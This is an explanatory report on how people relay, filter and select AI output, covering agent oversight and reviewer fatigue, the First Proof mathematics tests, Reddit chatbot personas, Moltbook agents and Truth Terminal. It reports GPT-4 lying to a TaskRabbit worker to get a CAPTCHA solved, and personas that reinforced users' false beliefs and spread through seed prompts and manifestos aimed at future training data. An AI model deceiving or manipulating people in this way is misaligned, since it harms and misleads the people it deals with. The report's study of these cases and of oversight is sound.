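An engineer who spent 40 hours a week doing nothing but reading would get through 9.4% of the output. If errors were spread evenly and the engineer caught every one they read, they would catch only 9.4% of them, a lower rate than that of Anthropic's testers. Engineers don't choose what to read at random, and much of the output is probably routine, so their catch rate would depend more on how well they choose what to read than on how carefully they read it.

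*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. The share of interactive sessions that employees spent on managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Anthropic's employees use far more AI than most people do, so few workplaces will have figures like these yet, but the figures show the pressure that builds up on a person in the middle. According to Hochstein, some employees have built agents that sort other agents' requests, partly because the agents present trivial and serious problems as equally urgent. The person then sees only the requests that the sorting agent selects.

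Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it. Users have to guard against harm while getting their own work done. They approve so many routine steps that they stop thinking about each one. Because the agent does the work, they also lose practice at it and the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. If a developer then treats these tired users' approvals as signs of good output and trains on them, the next model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

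This is a position paper, and some steps in its argument have stronger evidence than others. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session fits the claim about fatigue, but it can't show a lasting loss of skill. For evidence of lasting loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other kinds of automation and on early studies of people who use AI. In response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person must keep track of. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

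They suggest that agents finish a logical unit of work and present all of it for review at once. Organisations could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and not assign reviews to anyone who benefits when the work passes. Reviewers could also write down their own view before they see the agent's. This last would suit a relay, because the developer's hunch about the payment company is more useful to B if the developer formed it before reading A's report.

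Organisations could also plant known errors and record who misses them, much as the vendor did with Anthropic's testers. This measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, which an approval rate does not, and a reviewer who knows that errors are coming has more reason to look for them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance. They add that users may dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI.

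*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act will require some of this support. Companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

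These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An agent that repairs an online shop's checkout would probably fall into neither group.

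Being aware of automation bias doesn't guarantee that a person will catch bad output, and the article sets no minimum catch rate. Its most demanding rule is that nobody may act on a match from certain biometric identification systems until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are some exceptions, such as in policing and border control. Even two people may not be enough. If two of Anthropic's testers had judged each dangerous command separately, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would have objected only 25% of the time.

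## Case reports of researchers carrying messages during AI tests

When the people testing an AI model also carry messages to it from another model, or choose which of its answers to submit, the score reflects their work as well as the model's ability. The best-documented examples come from mathematics, where OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the same ten problems in February 2026 and then described what their staff had done. These are the companies' accounts of their own tests, and they include no controlled comparison.

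### Ten problems with hidden answers

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions from their own mathematical work to find out how well AI systems can do research mathematics. They had a proof of each, roughly five pages or less, that had never appeared online. They published the questions on 5 February, invited anyone to try them, and released the answers on 13 February.

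The First Proof organisers wanted to know what AI could do "without an expert in the loop", so in their own trials they gave public models one attempt per question, although they expected back-and-forth exchanges to produce better answers. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that these trials produced two correct proofs, for problems 9 and 10. A proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 already existed.

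### What OpenAI's staff passed on

OpenAI entered an unreleased model that was still in training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes what its staff did during the week. They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They ran a back-and-forth between the model and ChatGPT to verify proofs and improve their formatting and style. For some problems, they submitted what they judged to be the best of a few attempts.

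The exchanges with ChatGPT were a full AI-to-human-to-AI relay. The retried strategies were too when the earlier attempt came from an earlier version of the model, because a person took an idea from one version and gave it to the next.

OpenAI later added an appendix to its preprint with prompt patterns for simulating these exchanges. The blog post *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof* quotes parts of the appendix. According to those passages, staff "orchestrated the model work manually" for the published proofs, and the patterns come from an automatic procedure that staff tried after the deadline. The patterns therefore show what such messages could contain, but they are not a record of what staff typed.

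The pattern for solving a problem is an instruction to pursue a particular approach, with a blank for the approach. Suppose a problem has ten plausible approaches and only one works. If the model picks one at random and completes the proof half the time when it picks the right one, it succeeds in 5% of attempts. If someone who has seen the earlier attempts fills in the right approach, it succeeds in 50%. Naming one approach out of ten takes only 3.3 bits, and the model may have come up with the approach itself, so the person contributes by knowing which idea to try again.

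The verification pattern is to ask a model to list any gaps in a solution. With ChatGPT as the checker, OpenAI's model could use such a list to find where its proof needed work. Staff carried the messages, so they could leave out objections they thought were mistaken. This could matter a great deal, because a model that received every objection might have abandoned a sound proof. The models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment often gave up correct answers when a user contradicted them.

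In the revision pattern, the model is told that "the referee found some issues" with its solution. "Referee" could mean ChatGPT or a leading specialist, so the word is little help in judging how seriously to take the objection.

Whether this sort of feedback counts as mathematical help is debatable. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Google DeepMind's account of its own entry, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out that a request to clarify a technical step may contain no mathematical ideas, but add that only an expert can identify the weak points to ask about in problems this hard. Someone who asks "Why does step 12 hold?" about a twenty-step proof has told the model which step to recheck.

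Picking the best of a few attempts raises the apparent success rate even if the person adds nothing else, as in the earlier example of four separate sessions.

### Why five out of ten is not the model's score

When OpenAI posted its proofs on 14 February, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of them had a high chance of being correct. By 20 February, the company had concluded that its proof of problem 2 was wrong. At that point it thought at least five proofs, those of problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct, and several others were still under review.

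Staff probably helped least with problems 9 and 10. The model solved both when researchers first tried it, and public models had solved them in a single attempt. It solved the others later, as training continued. James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, recalls that the model solved problem 6 and then, two days later, problem 4. The total of five therefore combines the results of several versions of the model, each with whatever help it received.

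Nobody can now work out how much help went into each proof. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that the researchers did not keep clear records of the transcripts. OpenAI expects its automatic procedure to give results of roughly equal quality but had tried it on only one of the proofs, according to The Stack. If OpenAI had run the final version on all ten problems with and without its staff's messages before the answers came out, the difference, which might have been small, would have shown what the messages added.

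*The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a commentary, objects that the human input was strictly against the project's rules. The rules did exclude human mathematical ideas, but nobody enforced them, and OpenAI admits that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. The objection weakens the score more than the proofs, whose correctness doesn't depend on who helped. The proofs show what a strong model and a team of mathematicians can do together in about a week, but not what to expect from the model without the team.

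### Google DeepMind's two agents

Google DeepMind's staff handled far fewer messages. Feng and colleagues copied each problem word for word into Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the company's Gemini models. They then gave the output to Gemini with a prewritten prompt to check the proof, correct it if possible and format it. They never replied to the agent, even to ask about points they didn't understand. A person following such a fixed rule is much like the program with a published rule in the earlier comparison of relays.

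The team did make one choice. It ran two versions of the agent, each on a different base model, and both produced solutions to the same six problems and none for the other four.

| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
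| 10 | Correct | Correct |

Feng and colleagues named a "preferred solution" for each problem and acknowledge that they used their own expertise to do so. They report six out of ten problems solved. On its own, A solved four and B solved five, including the disputed problem 8. Picking between them at random would have given 4.5 on average, so the team's choices added about one and a half problems.

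This choice distorts the result much less than OpenAI's interventions could have. The agents had already finished, so it can't have helped either of them find a proof. The paper also gives the verdict on both agents' solutions, so readers can work out each agent's own score, which OpenAI's readers can't do.

Gemini's automatic check rejected an attempt by B at problem 3 but passed three solutions that experts then faulted, so it could not replace expert review. One of the three was A's proof for problem 7, which Gemini had marked as fixable and revised without removing the fatal error. The experts' verdicts also have limits, because DeepMind recruited the experts itself, some had ties to Google, and "correct" meant publishable after minor revisions. The disagreement over problem 8 was about how much missing detail that standard allows.

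The same paper describes a more hands-on attempt at problem 10, in which two researchers sampled several outputs from the public Gemini 3 Deep Think model and combined the best ones. Their solution was as efficient as the one Aletheia A had found alone, but took much less computing to find. Feng and colleagues don't count it as strictly autonomous. Human judgement seems to have replaced some of the brute computation that Aletheia used.

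Together, the two companies solved about eight of the ten problems, while the public solved three. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* lists better unreleased models, better software around the models, and undisclosed help from mathematicians as possible reasons for the gap. Outside teams also did more than type in the question. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos, who believed they had solved problems 3 and 10 with AI, concluded in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that one prompt isn't enough.

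### A second batch, run by the organisers

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers ran every test themselves for the next ten problems, in a procedure that lasted from March to June. Each system received a file of problems and had 24 hours to return its solutions without further interaction. Nobody could suggest a strategy, carry an objection from one model to another or pick the best of several attempts. The organisers also published the logs.

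Thirty mathematicians then refereed the solutions, which carried random animal names instead of the names of the systems. At least two mathematicians reviewed each solution. A solution passed if the verdict was "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions".

| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich, Aarhus and others) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
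| B: UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| D: Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems, but that total also involves selection because it counts only the best of four answers to each problem. The systems submitted 39 solutions, of which 17 (44%) passed.

Systems A, B and D are harnesses, programs that call a model many times and can pass its output from one call to the next. Software therefore did the relaying instead of people. System C used the same main model as A and B without a harness, so the results give some idea of what a harness adds. A solved problems 3 and 5, which C failed. C solved problem 6, where a technical fault left A without an answer. B solved the same five problems as C at 41 times the cost. Ten problems are too few to rank the systems, but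 OpenAI's entry in February didn't allow even this comparison, because nobody had entered the same model without the staff.

The referees found errors that a less careful reader could have missed. System C's proof of problem 4 relied on a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem. For problem 2, systems A and B closely followed a published proof without citing it, even using the same labels for its parts. The source of those ideas was lost even though no person was relaying messages.

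The test still involved some selection. The editors could see which system was which when they combined the referees' reports into a single verdict, though they published the reports so that others can check the verdict. Several public models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in system D, had also failed on all ten problems in preliminary tests. This may partly explain D's low score. Its developers also reported that timeouts corrupted some of its runs.

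The second batch also doesn't establish how well OpenAI's February model would have done alone. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers turned down offers to test the companies' most advanced internal models because they wanted results for systems that mathematicians could use.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

An older case shows how people can leave out the researcher's part when they retell a test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested how well the model could act on its own. In one test, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. It wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job site. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved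 the puzzle.

The evaluators were more involved than this version of the story suggests, in which GPT-4 thought of hiring a person, found one and lied, all by itself. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, a safety report published with the model, lists using services like TaskRabbit among the tasks the evaluators tested, so the idea of hiring someone was part of the test. The card also reports that GPT-4 had been "prompted to reason out loud" when it stated that it should not reveal that it was a robot. According to the evaluators, GPT-4 had no tool for using web pages, so a researcher operated the site for it.

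GPT-4 still came up with the excuse itself, so the episode is reasonable evidence that the model would deceive someone to complete a task. But it is poor evidence that GPT-4 could have completed the whole task unaided, and the system card reports that the evaluators found it ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources. Popular retellings kept the deception but dropped the qualifications, much as successive summaries in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment kept the city's name but lost the hedges.

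In this test, GPT-4's messages went to a person instead of a second AI, so it covers only the first half of a relay. The researcher may have passed the messages on without changing a word. But doing so can still make an AI system look more independent than it is if the audience doesn't know that a person delivered its messages.

### How many problems the model tried

A company that publishes its model's successes is choosing which outputs readers see. To judge the model, readers also need to know how many problems it tried. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*.

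With both numbers, a reader can work out that the model produced a solution or progress on 9.3% of the problems, or about one in eleven. From the 372 alone, a reader couldn't tell whether the model had succeeded on 93% of 400 problems, which would make it worth trying on almost any problem on the list, or on 0.9% of 40,000, which would mean trying it on a great many problems to get any result.

The denominator also affects how far to trust each result. Suppose that whoever checks the proofs wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts.

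| Problems tried | False results expected among the 372 |
|---|---|
| 400 | Fewer than 1 |
| 4,000 | About 37 |
| 40,000 | Possibly all of them |

In the last row, a 1% error rate on 40,000 failures would produce 400 false results even if the model had solved nothing. Proofs that a computer can check avoid this problem. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code for such a check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

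Error rates this low are hard to establish from a few cases. *QED* (2026), which describes an open-source proof-writing system, reports that its checker produced no false positives in 17 cases. A checker that wrongly accepted 16% of bad proofs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. *QED* also reports the total number of research projects, 18, of which five (28%) were solved. It does not report all the failures in full, partly because mathematicians are still working on some of the problems.

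QED's 28% and OpenAI's 9.3% aren't directly comparable because the problems were different. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, notes that headline results in this field refer to different targets and rely on different mixes of machine checking and human judgement. OpenAI's figure also includes partial progress, so its rate for complete solutions is at most 9.3% and probably lower.

Earlier announcements gave readers less information. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture during a test on "a collection of Erdős problems", questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That phrase could mean ten problems or a thousand. In August the company published results on ten more open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000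 worth of tokens, or $200 per problem. If the model had solved only one problem in eleven, and failures had cost as much as successes, each result would have cost about $2,200 including failures.

The number of attempts at each problem also matters, because with enough retries, staff may get a solution to publish even if the model nearly always fails. The phrase "mostly with a single prompt" largely rules this out for the October results, provided that staff also ran each prompt only once. A single prompt can still set off a lot of work. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes the prompt OpenAI released for a July 2026 proof. The prompt included instructions to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to spend at least eight hours before giving up.

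## Observed relaying between AI personas and agents online

Some people relay AI messages on public forums. Their posts are good evidence that the practice exists and of the forms it takes, but weak evidence of how common it is, because they leave out people who relay messages in private. The posts also rarely show what an AI system would have written without the person, because the original chat usually stays private.

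### Chatbot personas on Reddit

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes Reddit users who posted on behalf of a chatbot persona, a character with its own name and manner that had developed in their chats. Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites by hand, in case an AI assistant sabotaged or corrupted the research. She describes a typical course of events, although the timing and order varied.

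| 2025 | What typically happened |
|---|---|
| April | A user reported that ChatGPT, usually the GPT-4o model, had "awakened" |
| May | The user introduced the persona on Reddit, with a short preamble and a long statement by the persona |
| June | The two started a project, such as a forum, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights |
| July | The persona wrote nearly all the account's comments, sometimes in long exchanges with another user's persona |
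| August | Activity fell, around the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days |

In the July exchanges, users copied text between Reddit and their own chatbots, so each message passed through two people, as in Xavier's exchange over Slack. Users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas, and "spores", files that describe one persona so that it can continue in a new chat or another company's model. Some users published manifestos meant to reach the training data of later models.

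The people relaying the persona's messages added less and less of their own writing. At first they wrote an introduction, then they signed jointly with the persona, and eventually some neither wrote nor signed anything. This fits the idea that a relay who trusts the sender filters little, since someone who believes they are speaking for a conscious being has little reason to cut its words.

But Lopez found only a few transcripts of the private chats. A user who posted every reply in full would look the same on Reddit as one who discarded nine replies and posted the tenth. The accounts therefore suggest that users rewrote little, but they don't show how selective users were about what they posted.

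### Messages that are easy to copy

When personas talked to each other, their messages usually opened with a kind of call sign and closed with an elaborate sign-off. Adele Lopez thinks these were there partly to show the user which part of the chatbot's answer to copy.

If Lopez is right, the messages had adapted to being copied, and no model needed to plan this. Suppose users copy messages with a clear beginning and end twice as often as others, and each reply imitates the style of the message it answers. If half the messages have a clear beginning and end at first, the share rises to 67% after one round of copying, 80% after two and 89% after three. Lopez did not test her explanation, and a model writing in a ceremonial style might add openings and sign-offs anyway.

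The same technique could help in an ordinary relay. If A marked the start and end of its checkout report, the developer would probably be more likely to copy all of it.

A commenter on Lopez's survey describes carrying transcripts between several models during months in an altered mental state, which they later agreed resembled mania. To save space, they had the AI condense its persona into a short text, which they used to start new chats. They report that the same persona appeared in models from several companies, but that models trained to reason before answering tended to drop it.

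This is one person's memory of a time when they were unwell. Still, a short text can't hold much of a months-long conversation, so the receiving models probably supplied most of the persona. Lopez found that about half of the few seeds she tried worked, even on a newer ChatGPT model. Another commenter compares seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without passing on much information. On this view, a relay can reproduce a persona without conveying much of what the first model wrote.

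### Who was steering whom

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user and gets the user to help such personas spread. She thinks most of the cases qualify, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs. The blogger nostalgebraist objected that she had hardly described what the users believed, and argued that if they thought they were helping a sentient being in trouble, their behaviour was misguided altruism. They would also have taken part voluntarily, which a parasite's host typically doesn't.

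Lopez replied that consent is irrelevant, since an ant infected by a mind-altering fungus might feel happy too. But she agreed that most users acted out of altruism, curiosity and similar motives, so the two disagree more about the word than about what people did. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, these users had causal power because they could stop copying at any time, but those with false beliefs about what they were copying lacked epistemic access.

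Observers also disagree about whether the model or its users chose the content. Lopez points out that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same mystical themes, and that some were upset to find "their" insights on other accounts. This suggests that the themes came from the model. However, she had the impression that personas that rejected those themes mirrored their users' views, and that users had pushed the malicious personas in that direction. Several commenters argue that the personas amplified a sense of self-importance that users already had.

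Her method may also have exaggerated the similarity, because she treated certain recurring symbols as a good sign of such a persona and so was less likely to notice personas with a different style. Users also copied seeds from one another, which may have made their personas more alike.

Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was somewhere between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. One commenter noted that most people post little or nothing online. Nobody knows what share of affected users post. If 1% did, 10,000 visible cases would mean a million people, but if personas led most of their users to post often, the visible cases would be nearly all of them.

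By December 2025, only about half of the cases Lopez had tracked were still active. This is weak evidence of an overall decline, because people eventually drop most hobbies and the count leaves out new cases. Follow-up discussion in 2026 also drew a prediction from the parasite comparison. If copying selects for messages that spread well, distinct versions should develop for different routes, such as Reddit and Discord. If the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against the comparison.

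### Moltbook's human-directed agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network where AI agents post and comment, opened in late January 2026. Software delivers the messages, so nobody needs to copy them, but people can still influence what agents write. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write configuration files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner can also tell an agent to post something immediately. Early on, a security hole let people post directly as any agent.

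Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human-directed agents from autonomous ones by the timing of their posts. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes each agent at regular intervals, which are at least four hours for Moltbook. Li reasoned that an agent left alone posts regularly, while a person who prompts it at odd moments makes its timing irregular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap.

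| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share of classified agents | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | Not classified | 46,094 | | 82.4% |

The 54.8% figure therefore covers fewer than a fifth of the agents that posted or commented in the first two weeks. Li also had no sample of agents known to be autonomous or human-directed to check the method against.

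This test can easily label an agent "human-influenced" when no human has prompted it. Suppose an agent posts every four hours, but its owner's laptop is off for a day, so the gaps are 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours. The average is 10 hours and the standard deviation 10.4, which gives a coefficient of 1.04 and the "human-influenced" label. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other things that can make an unprompted agent's timing irregular, such as a mention by another agent, a technical retry or an owner running out of paid usage. It treats posting exactly on the hour or half-hour around the clock for a week as strong evidence of automation, but irregular timing as only weak evidence of a person.

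Researchers can also mistake regular timing for a lack of human direction. It suggests that nobody triggered each post by hand, but the owner may still have dictated the subject in a configuration file. People can also use scripts to run campaigns. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all on that day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

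For validation, Li used the shutdown after the security breach, when every agent lost its login and its owner had to restore access. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that human-directed agents returned first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li writes that agents with regular timing resumed before human operators did. Li also gives the shutdown's length as 44 hours, but the paper's start and end times are about 68 hours apart. Since every agent depended on its owner to log back in, the order of return may only show which owners were paying attention.

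Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the characteristics of owners' Twitter accounts, had no significant association with timing. Li interprets this as evidence that the three signs reflect different kinds of influence, but it also means that the other two don't support the timing method.

People may also influence agents without meaning to. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts of 10,659 Moltbook agents with their owners' tweets on 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users, even when the agents had no public description of their character. Luo and colleagues think agents pick up these traits from earlier conversations and from files on the owner's computer. An owner can therefore affect what an agent posts without writing,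 choosing or even reading it.

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that no method can determine who directed a single post, because a person's private instruction could have produced any post that an agent might write by itself. They allow a partial exception when an agent reacts to an unexpected event faster than a person could have typed an instruction. In that case the agent probably acted alone, but a slower reaction doesn't show whether a person was involved.

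Their argument means that readers can't be certain whether a human prompted a post, but they can still make a reasonable guess, because an instruction that could have produced it may be one that nobody was likely to write. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 61 days and most of Moltbook's 2.4 million posts, but reports that even with that much data it can't determine whether any given agent is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

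### From posts to screenshots

Most people who heard about Moltbook saw it in screenshots, so they read posts that other people had chosen. Sharing a screenshot changes only what outsiders see of Moltbook, whereas an owner who steers an agent changes what other agents read.

People could have produced a steady supply of alarming screenshots just by choosing which posts to share. By 31 January, Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day, and Li classed 0.43% of posts before the shutdown as anti-human. At that rate, about 185 such posts would appear each day. Willison called most of the content "complete slop" and thought the bots were prompting one another to talk like machines in science fiction, which is part of their training data.

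Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, including AI consciousness and a joke religion called Crustafarianism. Timing data was available for four of the first posters. Three posted irregularly and one was in the unclear range. Li emphasises that none was clearly autonomous, but only 15.3% of classified agents were, so four picked at random would include no autonomous agent 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

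Li's further evidence is that some themes faded after the restart. Anti-human posts fell by a factor of seven, which Li attributes to losing the people who had prompted them. But the phrase "my human", which Li traces to Moltbook's own instructions to agents, fell by a factor of almost four, more than talk of consciousness did. A theme can evidently fade even if it didn't depend on people prompting it.

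Li also claims that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to one another, with a half-life of 0.58 replies. The main evidence is that, in threads that irregular agents started, the average text shrank from 119 words in the opening post to 16 words two replies later. But a 16-word reply can still be entirely about the subject a person chose, so the drop in length is weak evidence of how long that person's influence lasts.

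### Truth Terminal's editor

Owners of agents on Moltbook mostly influenced posts before the agents wrote them. Andy Ayrey also intervened after his AI had written a post. In 2024 he created Truth Terminal, an AI account on X, by further training Meta's Llama 70b model on his conversations with Claude Opus. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) quotes him as saying in July 2024, about a month after the account's first post, that "there's no unsupervised posting yet".

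In *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (Lazar, 2024), Ayrey describes his arrangement with Truth Terminal that October. He filtered out racism and selected which posts the model replied to, but otherwise let it post anything. He was therefore in a position to relay messages in both directions when Truth Terminal exchanged posts with Fi, another AI account.

Ayrey's account in CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* suggests that he did more than filter out racism. He describes selecting "branches" of the output, finding the salient parts and working towards novelty. This apparently means generating several continuations, choosing one and generating more from there. With four continuations at each of ten steps, he would be choosing among about a million possible texts, even if the model wrote every word.

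The model also influenced Ayrey, who told CIP that its humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. He had a financial interest as well. After an unknown person created a cryptocurrency based on one of Truth Terminal's running jokes, the account promoted it, and the account's holding was soon worth over a million dollars. Lazar reports that Ayrey held tokens worth more than $800,000.

Buyers evidently cared whether an AI was writing the posts, because the token's price plunged when someone took a spelling mistake as a sign that Truth Terminal was not really an AI. But Ayrey could have shaped the account's character just as much by choosing among the model's drafts as by typing the posts himself, and the published posts don't include the drafts he passed over.
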